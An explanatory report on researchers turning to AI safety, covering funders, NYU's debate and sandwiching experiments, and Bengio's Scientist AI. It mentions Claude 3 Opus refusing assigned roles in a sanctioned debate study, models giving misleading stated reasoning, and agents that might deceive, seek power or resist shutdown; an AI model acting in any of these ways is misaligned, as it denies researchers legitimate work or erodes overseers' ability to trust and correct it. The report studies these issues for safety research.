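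Schmidt grants limit indirect costs, which pay for things like buildings and administration, to 10 percent of the total. American research universities usually recover much more than that on federal grants, so the university has to cover more of a Schmidt project's running costs. This makes the grants less attractive to a university than to a professor. A dean could reasonably worry about this if half the department turned to safety, but it shouldn't matter much for one lab.

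Coefficient Giving also pays for people, and gave $412,500 over two years to a project led by Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton University, both in Canada. Their team of doctoral students and a postdoc will work on software that coordinates several AI agents, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). They plan to teach such systems unwritten rules, such as when an answer would leak private information, by showing them examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. The grant comes to about $206,000 a year for two professors' teams, enough for a few people but not for a new group.

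Some grants pay for recruitment as well as research. Coefficient Giving gave the University of Texas at Austin $885,000 over two years for research and "field-building", which usually means courses, events and fellowships that bring new people into a subject. Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin* dates the gift to December 2024. Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox lead the work.

An "AI safety donation" can pay for very different things, as the gifts at Toronto show. In January 2026, the university announced $700,000 from Good Ventures, the foundation that has long paid for most of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends. According to University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), the money supports Geoffrey Hinton's work as a public advocate for AI safety, including choosing which events to attend. It doesn't pay for a lab. Hinton's base for this work is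 the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which was established in 2019, before the recent pivots, with a gift from another foundation. Roger Grosse holds a chair named after the institute's donors. A chair usually supports a professor for years regardless of research topic, so it should leave much more freedom than a project grant.

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction, supports researchers by lending them time on its computers instead of giving them money. Its *CAIS Compute Cluster* describes a cluster of 80 A100s, powerful AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2020. More than 150 researchers were using it, about two per chip, and they had produced about 100 papers. These figures are probably a few years old, because the accompanying list of professors still places David Krueger at Cambridge, and he has since moved to Montreal.

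Free computing went mainly to people who already had labs. The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* said the cluster was primarily for professors because capacity was limited. It listed 256 chips, so the cluster may have shrunk or the Center may have set part of it aside. The Center no longer accepts outside applications, so a professor turning to safety now would need another source, such as Schmidt Sciences or, in New York, Empire AI.

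### Do a few funders set the topics?

Concern about the funders' influence predates most of these groups. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that Open Philanthropy became the main source of grants for work on extreme risks from AI, giving $330 million by 2023. They argue that its position let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels, and cite critics who see the field as a near-monoculture.

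Mistakes in funding AI safety may be hard to correct because nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant prevented. An environmental charity can measure water quality or count species, but a safety funder must judge applications partly by its own theory of where the danger lies. If that theory is wrong, the results may not show it for a long time.

The same funders and advisers recur across these groups. Coefficient Giving has paid for work at Carnegie Mellon, Waterloo, Cornell and Austin. *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reports that it also backed Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, under its old name, as did Schmidt Sciences. When Schmidt Sciences joined the coalition behind the Alignment Project, according to its announcement, the advisory board included Bengio and Zico Kolter, both of whom it had funded, and Goldwasser, now a founder of RESI. In New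 York, Secunda led the donors to the new centre and chairs Empire AI, which supplies the centre's computers. A professor with an unfashionable idea may therefore meet the same people several times when seeking funding, though none of this is improper and a young field has few experts to ask.

The usual argument for outside funding is that established labs couldn't afford to change subject without it. Schmidt Sciences argued in 2025 that university researchers lacked the resources to contribute effectively, and the Center for AI Safety makes a similar argument about access to large models. Both have an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because existing grants usually tie students to the old subject. It is weaker for theory, since a mathematician who turns to alignment needs time and perhaps a student or two. Scott Aaronson started working on alignment years before the grant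 for his Austin group.

Recipients' earlier work is a better guide to the funders' influence. Kolter is using Schmidt money to study why an attack designed for one AI model often works on others. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* notes that Kolter had long worked on safety and robustness. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois received Schmidt money to test how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks, a project related to Kang's other work, according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. The papers from the Center for AI Safety's cluster include one on detecting malicious Android apps and another on making image-recognition systems harder to fool, both of which would have fit in a security or computer vision lab in 2019.

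In these cases, the funders seem to have picked people whose interests already suited them. That is still influence, because only the chosen labs can take more students, but it is slower and weaker than paying professors to change their minds. Funders probably steer professors' research more often than it appears from this sample. They like to announce grants to people with a record in the subject, and a professor who changed a proposal to fit a funding call has little reason to mention it.

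Funders' clearest attempts to influence what people study involve students. Open Philanthropy made a grant for two of Elad Hazan's students, and one of its fellowships helped pay for Andriushchenko's doctorate years before the Tübingen group existed. This makes sense for a funder, since a student costs less than a professor, has less to give up and may work in the field for forty years. If the funders do create a monoculture, it is more likely to come from funding students than from converting tenured professors.

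The funders also have different priorities. Schmidt Sciences' first programme paid for tests of existing language models, while Coefficient Giving pays for a centre at Carnegie Mellon whose members think the field may focus too much on existing models. Governments and companies also fund safety research. The Alignment Project's first round made 60 awards, and its total funding has reached £27 million from public, corporate and charitable sources, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, runs a fund that chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists one at Illinois on the cybersecurity risks of agents and one at Toronto on how groups of AI agents might regulate themselves through sanctions. Company money makes labs less dependent on two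 or three philanthropists, but it makes some of them dependent on the firms whose products they test.

The balance between universities and other institutions may change faster than the list of topics. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution in July 2026, which Coefficient's chief executive called its biggest technical safety grant so far. Of this, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, but the remaining $108 million is still roughly ten times what Schmidt Sciences gave its first 27 projects combined. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution expects much more money to reach the field from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's public share offering. University labs could also benefit, because Resolution plans to pass a small part of its grant to outside researchers.

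For a lab that has just changed subject, the length of a grant may matter more than the funder's opinions. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies how AI systems interact, describes a 2026 call that Schmidt Sciences ran with the foundation. It offered up to $1 million for only one or two years. The Waterloo and Tübingen grants also last two years, while a doctorate often takes five. If nobody renews the grant, a third-year student halfway through a thesis on AI agents needs other funding, a teaching post or a new topic.

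## What happened to the alignment group at New York University?

Sam Bowman founded the Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU) in 2022. That summer he also took leave to join the AI company Anthropic, where he still works. Over the next two years the group ran experiments on scalable oversight. It is now unclear who leads the group.

### From language tests to alignment

Bowman previously studied how to measure whether computers understand language. In *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2023), an interview with one of his former advisors, he recalled that the best existing test of reasoning about sentences had about a hundred examples, far too few to train a neural network. So as a doctoral student at Stanford, he led the creation of SNLI, a collection of about 500,000 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers, paid to do small online tasks, saw one sentence and wrote three more: one that followed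 from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. A model then had to sort the pairs into these three types.

Contradiction was hard to explain to people with no training in linguistics, so the instructions told them that two sentences contradicted each other if they couldn't plausibly both be captions for the same photograph. This worked, but it filled the collection with sentences about children and dogs in parks, and models could score well by memorising which everyday details go together. Bowman joined NYU in 2016 and worked with Adina Williams and others on a successor, MultiNLI, which used ten kinds of text, including news articles and phone calls. Models were trained on five kinds and tested on all ten. To Bowman's surprise, they did about as well on the kinds they hadn't been trained on as on the others.

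He also helped to create GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. Some early papers left out one task as impossible, but models began to solve it soon afterwards.

In the group's founding post on NYU's website, Bowman gave this speed as one of his reasons for changing subject. Models had matched people on most of the tests researchers took seriously in 2018 or 2019. Much of the progress was also accidental, since nobody had designed GPT-3 to learn new tasks from a few examples. He thought another decade or so at this rate could plausibly bring human-like language use, reasoning and planning. If the resulting systems were also too opaque to supervise, they might seek power or deceive people to pursue goals nobody had intended.

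Bowman considered whether all research that could lead to powerful AI should stop. He rejected the idea because it would require unprecedented surveillance and give up most of the benefits. The alternative was to ensure that people build such systems responsibly, which requires technical methods, their adoption by every serious developer, and good government. He chose to work on the technical methods because many of the open problems looked like research on language. Scott Aaronson had similarly waited for a question that suited his training.

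In the post, Bowman acknowledged some influence from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He had encountered the movement by donating to charities unrelated to AI, and said it had brought some of these ideas to his attention. He had recently received tenure, so the change of subject didn't put his job at risk.

### A label and about a dozen people

Bowman acknowledged that he was founding little, writing that university labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people" in existing departments. The name signalled that he and about a dozen researchers would choose projects with these risks in mind. The initial group also included a second professor, an outside advisor, research scientists and doctoral students.

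NYU's early 2023 job advertisement, *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, shows how much the group relied on neighbouring research groups. The new researcher would also join the university's data science centre, a machine-learning lab of eighteen professors and a language group of five. These offered more than 30 high-end AI chips "on a good day", plus some cloud computing. The job paid at least $90,000 a year for a renewable one-year term, and the researcher would lead projects with help from students and junior staff.

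Open Philanthropy provided some of the group's money. It reports one grant of $40,000 over three years, made through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for a project by Bowman on data for alignment research. That would have covered less than half a year of the advertised salary, so the group must have had other funding.

The founding post set out a first slate of research:

- **Debate and related schemes.** These use an AI system's own abilities to help people supervise it, even when the system is unreliable.
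- **Sandwiching.** People try to do a task reliably with the help of a model that has some knowledge or skill they lack but can't be trusted to use it well. The name comes from choosing tasks on which the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of experts, who can check the results.
- **Generalisation of truthfulness.** If training makes a model truthful on simple questions, will it also be truthful on difficult ones?
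- **Stated reasoning.** Models often write out steps before giving an answer. The question is how far those steps can differ from what actually determines the answer.
- **The difficulty of alignment.** This included tests and public competitions that might show how hard the problem is.

### Does debate help a judge?

Most of the group's best-documented work was on debate. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had proposed having two copies of an AI system argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, telling the truth is the better strategy, and training a system to win should make it more honest.

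Bowman's first results, from before or shortly after the group was named, were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write a convincing case for a right answer and another for a wrong one. Reading both cases didn't help people who hadn't read the whole text. That October, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

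The group then made the debates interactive. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each debater defended one of two answers and could show the judge short, verified quotations. After each round the judge could ask questions, state a probability for each answer, and either end or continue the debate. Most of the 19 participants were undergraduates on NYU's debate team. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said the researchers had hired half the team.

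For comparison, other judges heard from a single expert randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer, a setup the researchers called consultancy. It represents a bad case of training chatbots on people's preferences, which may reward answers that merely sound true.

In 2024 the group tried the same comparison with a much larger gap in expertise. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, people who couldn't program had to decide which of two outputs a short piece of code would produce, while language models argued the case. The table gives the share of sessions in which the judge chose correctly.

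| Who argued | Subject | Debate | Consultancy | Number of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Stories | 84% | 74% | 154 and 96 |
| GPT-4 | Stories | 78% | 80% | 87 and 76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Easy code | 80% | 100% | 10 and 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Harder code | 80% | 90% | 10 and 10 |

Debate did better than consultancy only when people did the arguing. Even that result is fairly fragile, because a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in 25 if the two methods were equally good. The researchers also introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, so the participants weren't quite the same.

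The judges' scores support debate somewhat more strongly than accuracy alone does. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue. A judge who was immediately certain and correct would get 0, and one who said 50-50 and stopped would get −1. Confident mistakes were heavily penalized, with 90 percent on the wrong answer scoring about −3.3. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. Judges in the other three story settings averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, worse than if they had answered 50-50 at the start.

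Consultancy with AI models did well mainly because the models were unconvincing when they argued for wrong answers. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40 percent of the time. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right more often if it argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than for the right one (74 percent). In one code session, the function counted sentences beginning with the word "I", and the consultant had to defend the claim that "Hello world" contained such a sentence. Its appeal to the function's abstract and metaphorical logic did not persuade the judge.

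Claude 3 Opus caused a different problem by refusing any instruction that hinted at misleading the judge. On easy questions it sometimes switched sides. On harder questions it was a little more likely to lie, but the honest debater also made more mistakes. The group dropped the project after the two pilots in the table. The postmortem does not count this as evidence against debate, which seems right, because testing a defence against persuasive liars requires a model that will lie persuasively. The postmortem suggests that AI companies might have suitable models that they had not trained to refuse. A university group could have tried to make one from an open model, but that would have taken a lot of extra work.

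The group next trained a small open model to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first trained a version of Llama 3 on debates from earlier experiments, including the human ones from NYU. They then had it generate speeches and trained it to favor those that made the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on people's verdicts. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to be persuasive produced no such gain. Arnesen, Rein and Michael said in a progress report that they hoped open models and code would support this research outside the major AI companies.

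Much of debate's advantage in that study, however, came from the judge reading both sides. Most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy disappeared when the judge read speeches by two consultants who never saw each other's arguments.

Later work by an outside team suggests the same. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer a coding problem or logic puzzle, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was right. Unlike the NYU judges, this one could see the whole problem. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, adding 7 to 16 points to a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from the judge endorsing fewer wrong answers. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

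In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are few, and that they haven't shown the method works on questions whose answers no program can check. Supervisors will most need help with those questions. The 2018 idea therefore survives as the more modest claim that a competent second opinion can help a judge who is willing to check it.

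### The rest of the slate

The first sandwiching experiment took place mostly at Anthropic. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chatbot to consult. Some questions came from specialist exams. Others were about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. People with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

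These results rest on four people per task. A fifth person in each group was excluded for doing better unaided than the model, because sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model at the task. The exclusion makes sense, but it shows how narrow the range of suitable tasks and people can be. The experiment is good evidence that Bowman had changed his research subject, but much weaker evidence of what NYU's students were doing.

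*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a well-known 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, took up another part of the programme, the reasoning that models give for their answers. Michael and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can give misleading explanations of how they reached an answer. A supervisor who approves a model's written steps may therefore be approving reasoning that the model didn't use.

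David Rein, a joint first author of the human debate study, also led *GPQA*, a test of graduate-level science reasoning. Hard science questions are useful for sandwiching because experts can check answers that other people can't. Like GLUE, however, *GPQA* has become too easy for the leading models. By May 2026, Elasky and colleagues were listing it among the tests on which these models, including openly available ones, succeed.

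In 2022, several members of the group helped run the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Bowman told Potts that it awarded several third prizes, but that no entry revealed anything big enough to change how researchers think about scaling, which was the standard for first prize. That was mildly reassuring, although a contest lasting five or six months could easily have missed something.

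None of these papers directly tests whether truthfulness carries over from easy questions to hard ones. That question is perhaps the agenda item closest to MultiNLI, which also trained models on one kind of material and tested them on another.

### What Bowman kept and what he left behind

Bowman changed his questions much more than his methods. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, he described his group's focus as benchmarking, data collection, human feedback and empirical analysis, and ruled out theory and model design. Like building SNLI, running the debate experiments required skill in writing instructions that people can follow, finding reliable participants and keeping them from taking shortcuts. The stories and questions came from QuALITY, a reading test that Bowman and colleagues had built, and each debate set the right answer against the most tempting wrong one.

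The participants changed more. For SNLI, Bowman had used anonymous crowdworkers with little screening. As models improved, he needed fewer but better examples, so he moved to freelancers he knew individually and then to Surge AI, a data-labelling company that vets its workers. Surge also supplied the participants for the sandwiching experiment. When the group later hired competitive debaters, it collected a few hundred sessions over several months, compared with half a million sentence pairs in about ten weeks for SNLI.

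Bowman's group did less work on his older topics but didn't drop them. An earlier university page by Bowman lists alignment and evaluation as the group's focus, with syntax and semantics (the structure and meaning of sentences) only "at times". He told Potts that he was content for the kind of reasoning SNLI tests to become less central to evaluation, since models had largely mastered the basic cases and the pressing practical questions were about other things. His explanation suggests that work on these topics would probably have declined even if he had never become interested in safety.

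Other people at NYU could still supervise work on language. The Machine Learning for Language group's page lists six leaders, including Bowman and Tal Linzen, who also has a post in linguistics; the 2023 job advertisement listed five. Linzen would be an obvious advisor for a student interested in syntax, but there is no record that Bowman handed a project or a student over to him.

The two subjects could overlap, as they did for one student, Angelica Chen. According to the NYU Center for Data Science, Kyunghyun Cho and Bowman advised her, and she was interested in language understanding and in whether models are robust and generalise. She also co-wrote the first debate paper in April 2022, evidently without giving up her other interests, and she had a second advisor who stayed at NYU. Her case alone can't show how most of the lab responded to the change.

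### Who leads the group now?

Bowman seems to have expected a fairly short absence at first. The founding post described plans to hire a couple of doctoral students in the next admissions round, and in February 2023 he spoke to Potts about what he would do as his sabbatical ended. But on his NYU page, *Advising and Admissions*, Bowman announced that he would take no new students, visitors or staff in 2023-24 or 2024-25, and directed applicants to others in the group. He continued to advise research at NYU while spending most of his time leading a team at Anthropic. His NYU profile, *Sam Bowman*, later listed him as on leave until at least spring 2025.

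Bowman has not returned to NYU, but he still works on alignment at a company, Anthropic. The page *Sam Bowman* from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, describes him as leading a group there on AI alignment and welfare, with a particular focus on evaluation. Ideas and people also moved between NYU and Anthropic. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* drew on a debate agenda "developed at NYU and Anthropic" and thanked Michael, Rein and Samuel Arnesen.

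Accounts conflict over who leads the NYU group. Bowman writes on his website that he led it "during 2022-24". Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* gives the same dates and refers to the time "when I was active at NYU". But on 30 July 2026, NYU announced that Bowman leads the group with He He and Mengye Ren, both assistant professors of computer science and data science.

Bowman knows better than the university how he spends his time, and he has little reason to understate his role. The university may still count him as a leader because he remains on its faculty, or it may have reused an old description. So He He and Ren probably run the group now. He He and Bowman had worked closely before, and they jointly supervised Shi Feng, a postdoc who took part in the code debates and is now an assistant professor at George Washington University. NYU's announcement doesn't describe how Bowman, He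 He and Ren divide their duties, so it's unclear whether He He or Ren is in charge overall, or whether each runs a lab under a shared name.

The announcement marked a $25,000 gift from Microsoft, which had chosen the group for a worldwide network of researchers who test AI systems for weaknesses. The group can spend the money on any of its research, but the gift is less than a third of the minimum salary in the 2023 advertisement. The group therefore still exists, though it is harder to establish how much it does. The NYU Alignment Research Group began as a label, and its home page refers readers to individual researchers' pages for publications and funding.

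## What changed in Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal?

Yoshua Bengio remained a professor at the University of Montreal, whereas Bowman went to work for a company. But Bengio founded a nonprofit for his new research and let his lab shrink. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and had founded Mila, the AI institute his lab belongs to.

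### Why he changed subject

Bengio writes in *Research* that his pivot began at the start of 2023. The earlier topics he lists include representation learning, in which a network learns which features of the data matter, and the first neural language models. He also worked on generative models, which produce new examples resembling their training data, and on attention, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input and made today's chatbots possible. The applications included medical images and drug discovery. For almost a decade he had been trying to give networks slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call system 2.

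His August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, explains why he stopped. He had read Stuart Russell's book on the dangers of superhuman AI before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more struck by how well it worked. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, probably because it used more computing power and data rather than any new principle.

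Bengio had also spent over two years on a way of training large networks that might give them the reasoning ability they still lacked. Given that possibility and how far scale had already brought models, he revised his estimate of when AI would reach human level to 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He left his earlier programme partly because it might succeed, unlike the many language researchers who had to change topic because ChatGPT had already solved the problems they worked on.

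In an open letter in October 2026 (*Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*), Bengio described his attitude before ChatGPT as motivated reasoning, or believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. The 2023 essay described the same pressure within months of the change, so his account is not only hindsight. The Logic's *Yoshua Bengio to focus on safe applications for AI* reported his new focus soon after the May 2023 statement on extinction.

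Bengio took longer to develop a detailed research plan. In *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he said he had felt "desperate" during that period and did not know how to fix the problem. He and his colleagues published the first long account of his solution in February 2025, so a student who wanted to follow him in 2023 had at most an outline to work from.

### How Scientist AI should work

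*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Companies are mostly building agents, and the paper argues that training an agent to imitate or please people can give it goals that nobody chose, such as avoiding being switched off. Scientist AI would have no goals. Its world model would generate theories that explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

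According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, the developers could train the model on most of the text that today's models learn from, but would label it differently. They would label a sentence somebody wrote as a communication act, and the model would have to explain why the person wrote it. They would label mathematical proofs, scientific measurements and the output of computer code as facts. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief, but an ordinary language model learns only that people write such sentences.

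The answers come from Bayesian inference, which weighs each theory by how probable it is given the data:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Scientist AI estimates the chance of serious harm by summing over all the theories, each weighted by its probability. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a folder. Scientist AI gives a probability of 0.9 to the theory that a backup exists, in which case the chance of harm is 1 percent, and 0.1 to the theory that there is no backup, in which case the chance is 80 percent. The total is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089, or about 9 percent. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would estimate 1 percent. If the operator's limit is 5 percent, Scientist AI blocks the action.

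Bengio and his co-authors call this use a guardrail. They also want Scientist AI to help human researchers form and test hypotheses, and to help build more capable AI safely.

Even a system that only predicts can influence the world, because people act on predictions. An election forecast, for example, may change how people vote. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true, a system could score well by making self-fulfilling forecasts. The 2025 plan therefore keeps the training objective separate from real-world interactions. It also lets users ask about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect.

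The team turned this idea into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which LawZero announced that July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The argument's central condition is consequence-invariance, which means that the effects of the predictor's outputs must not influence what it predicts. Together with further assumptions about accuracy, this condition implies a limit on the risk of harm.

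A real system might not meet the conditions. When Wiblin interviewed him, Bengio's team planned to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also planned to retrain existing open models, which would be quicker but would lose the mathematical guarantees. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so a predictor with goals is unlikely to arise by accident. This conclusion holds only if nothing in the training favours such predictors, so it also depends on consequence-invariance.

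According to Wiblin, critics also say that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, since companies' models are advancing fast and are expensive to match. Bengio replies in part that the stakes justify trying several approaches. He used to present Scientist AI as a non-agent, but he now wants to build agents from it by using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal safely. He believes the guarantees can carry over to these agents. They would cover only harm that an AI does of its own accord, not harm that people use it to do.

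### What it reuses from the group's earlier work

The sum over theories is usually impossible to compute because there are too many theories to list. Bengio's group had been working on this kind of problem since at least 2021, when it introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, partly for drug discovery. Chemists want many different promising molecules, since most will fail later tests, but an ordinary search tends to settle on a few similar ones. A GFlowNet builds a molecule piece by piece and learns to produce each finished molecule with a probability proportional to its score. If one molecule scores 4 and another scores 1, the network produces the first four times as often but still produces the second.

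Researchers can get from there to Scientist AI in four steps:

1. **Replace the score with plausibility.** By Bayes' rule, a theory's probability given the data is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by how well it predicts the data. If the score is that product, the network produces theories in proportion to how probable they are, without anyone having to list them all.
2. **Replace molecules with causes.** Bengio's student Tristan Deleu, Nikolay Malkin and others used GFlowNets to infer which variables in a dataset affect which others, in a paper listed in Mila's *Nikolay Malkin*. Each "object" the network builds is then a diagram of causes, which is already a simple scientific theory.
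3. **Replace diagrams with sentences.** A 2024 paper whose authors included Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and Eric Elmoznino applied this kind of inference to large language models. A later one, listed in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio*, attached a hidden true-or-false label to each step of a model's written reasoning and trained a model to infer the labels.
4. **Explain what people say.** In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes Scientist AI's explanations as honest chains of reasoning that account for the observed facts, including what people write.

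In the general technique, called amortized inference, researchers train a network once, using a lot of computation, so that it can later give approximate answers quickly. Mila's *Minsu Kim* lists GFlowNets as one way to do this, and there are others. Scientist AI draws more clearly on Bayesian inference than on GFlowNets, since a team could build the predictor with a different training method.

Bengio's work on system 2 has also continued. The abstract of a 2026 paper listed on his Mila page describes combining a fast predictor with slower reasoning about statements and their causes. Unexpected progress in this kind of ability alarmed him in 2023. He now thinks it could make Scientist AI both more capable and more honest than ordinary models. If he is right, someone could presumably use the same reasoning method to build a more capable model without making it honest.

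### From Mila to LawZero

Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director on 28 March 2025. In the announcement, Mila (2025) quoted him as saying that his safety work took a lot of time and was hard to reconcile with the job's administrative duties. He became Mila's scientific advisor and continued to supervise "dozens" of master's and doctoral students.

Mila did not turn to safety with its founder. After an interim period, Hugo Larochelle, a former doctoral student of Bengio's who had led Google's AI research lab in Montreal, became scientific director. In BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*, Larochelle listed his priorities as good research, helping professors and students commercialize their work, and supporting new start-ups. He described himself as "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but thought businesses should adopt it widely.

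On 3 June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero to build Scientist AI. It already had more than 15 researchers, according to LawZero (2025). Mila had housed the project during its start-up and became its operating partner. Donors initially gave US$30 million, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the initial sum at $40 million, which is about the same if it means Canadian dollars. By April 2026, the total from philanthropists was about $35 million, according to Wiblin.

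The governments of Canada and Germany have since given LawZero C$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is roughly seven times the initial donations and far more than the grants most university safety groups receive. LawZero said at its launch that being a nonprofit would insulate it from market and government pressures, but two governments now appear to be its largest funders. The money still wouldn't pay for a full-scale model to rival the companies' best, which Wiblin says would take billions.

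### What the students did

Bengio is recruiting research scientists and engineers, but he says on his *Research* page that he takes no new students, so that he can reduce the size of his "very large" group and dedicate himself to Scientist AI. Two versions of his Mila page give a rough estimate of how much the group has shrunk.

| People listed | About 2024 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 81 | 27 |
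| Doctoral students | 27 | 8 |
| Doctoral students with another main supervisor | 9 | 4 |
| Postdocs | 8 | 4 |
| Research interns | 15 | 1 at most |

The totals include visitors, outside collaborators and some former students, so the doctoral figures are more informative. With five-year degrees, a group of 27 doctoral students would normally lose 10 to 12 in two years, but Bengio's lost 19 in about that time. Bengio had probably already slowed admissions by 2024, or some students may have moved to other supervisors.

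At least three students who joined before 2023 kept their old subjects. Salem Lahlou defended a thesis in December 2023, less than a year after the pivot began, which left little time to change. The doctoral work covered reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), uncertainty and probabilistic modelling, according to *Salem Lahlou*. Deleu, who had more time, lists probabilistic modelling and causal discovery in *Tristan Deleu*, and mentions a job at Valence Labs, part of the drug-discovery company Recursion, in the final year of the doctorate.

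Moksh Jain, who co-wrote the 2021 GFlowNet paper, had even more time and continued to work on probabilistic inference, the design of experiments and drug discovery. One of the eight selected publications listed in *Moksh Jain* is about safety. It uses GFlowNets to write varied prompts that elicit harmful answers from a language model, so that developers can train the model to resist them. This is much the same problem as finding varied molecules, which may be why Jain could contribute to safety research without giving up the earlier work.

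Jean-Pierre Falet is the clearest example of a student working on AI safety. Falet finished a master's degree in neuroscience in 2023, using machine learning to study cause and effect in medicine. An early profile, Mila's *Jean-Pierre Falet*, describes doctoral research on human-like cognition with an emphasis on AI safety. Falet is now completing the doctorate under Bengio while working as a research scientist at LawZero, according to MATS's *Jean-Pierre Falet*.

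These cases fit the idea that existing students keep their subjects while new ones take up the advisor's latest interest. But the comparison is only between three students and one, and people with up-to-date web pages may not be typical. Falet may also have chosen Bengio because of the new subject. The group can't provide much better evidence, because Bengio stopped taking new students before many could join after the pivot.

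People other than the four students above did much of the early work on Scientist AI. The 2025 plan had 13 authors, and none of those students was among them. Twelve of the 13 gave Mila as an affiliation, but only Bengio and Oliver Richardson also gave the University of Montreal. One author, Matt MacDermott, had come to Mila as an intern while a doctoral student at Imperial College London, according to MATS's *Provably safe AI*. Another, Sören Mindermann, already had a doctorate from Oxford, according to SCAI's *Sören Mindermann* (2025). Bengio seems to have built the new programme mainly by bringing in new people rather than redirecting his existing students.

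His publications changed more gradually. In a batch of 12 papers on his Mila page from about 2024, two were about safety. In two batches from autumn 2026, nine of 23 were about safety or the governance of AI. The others included papers on antibodies, climate models, energy use in buildings and GFlowNets. Bengio told Wiblin that he spends essentially all of his time on Scientist AI and policy, so collaborators and remaining students probably do most of the work on the older subjects.

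### Salaried staff instead of students

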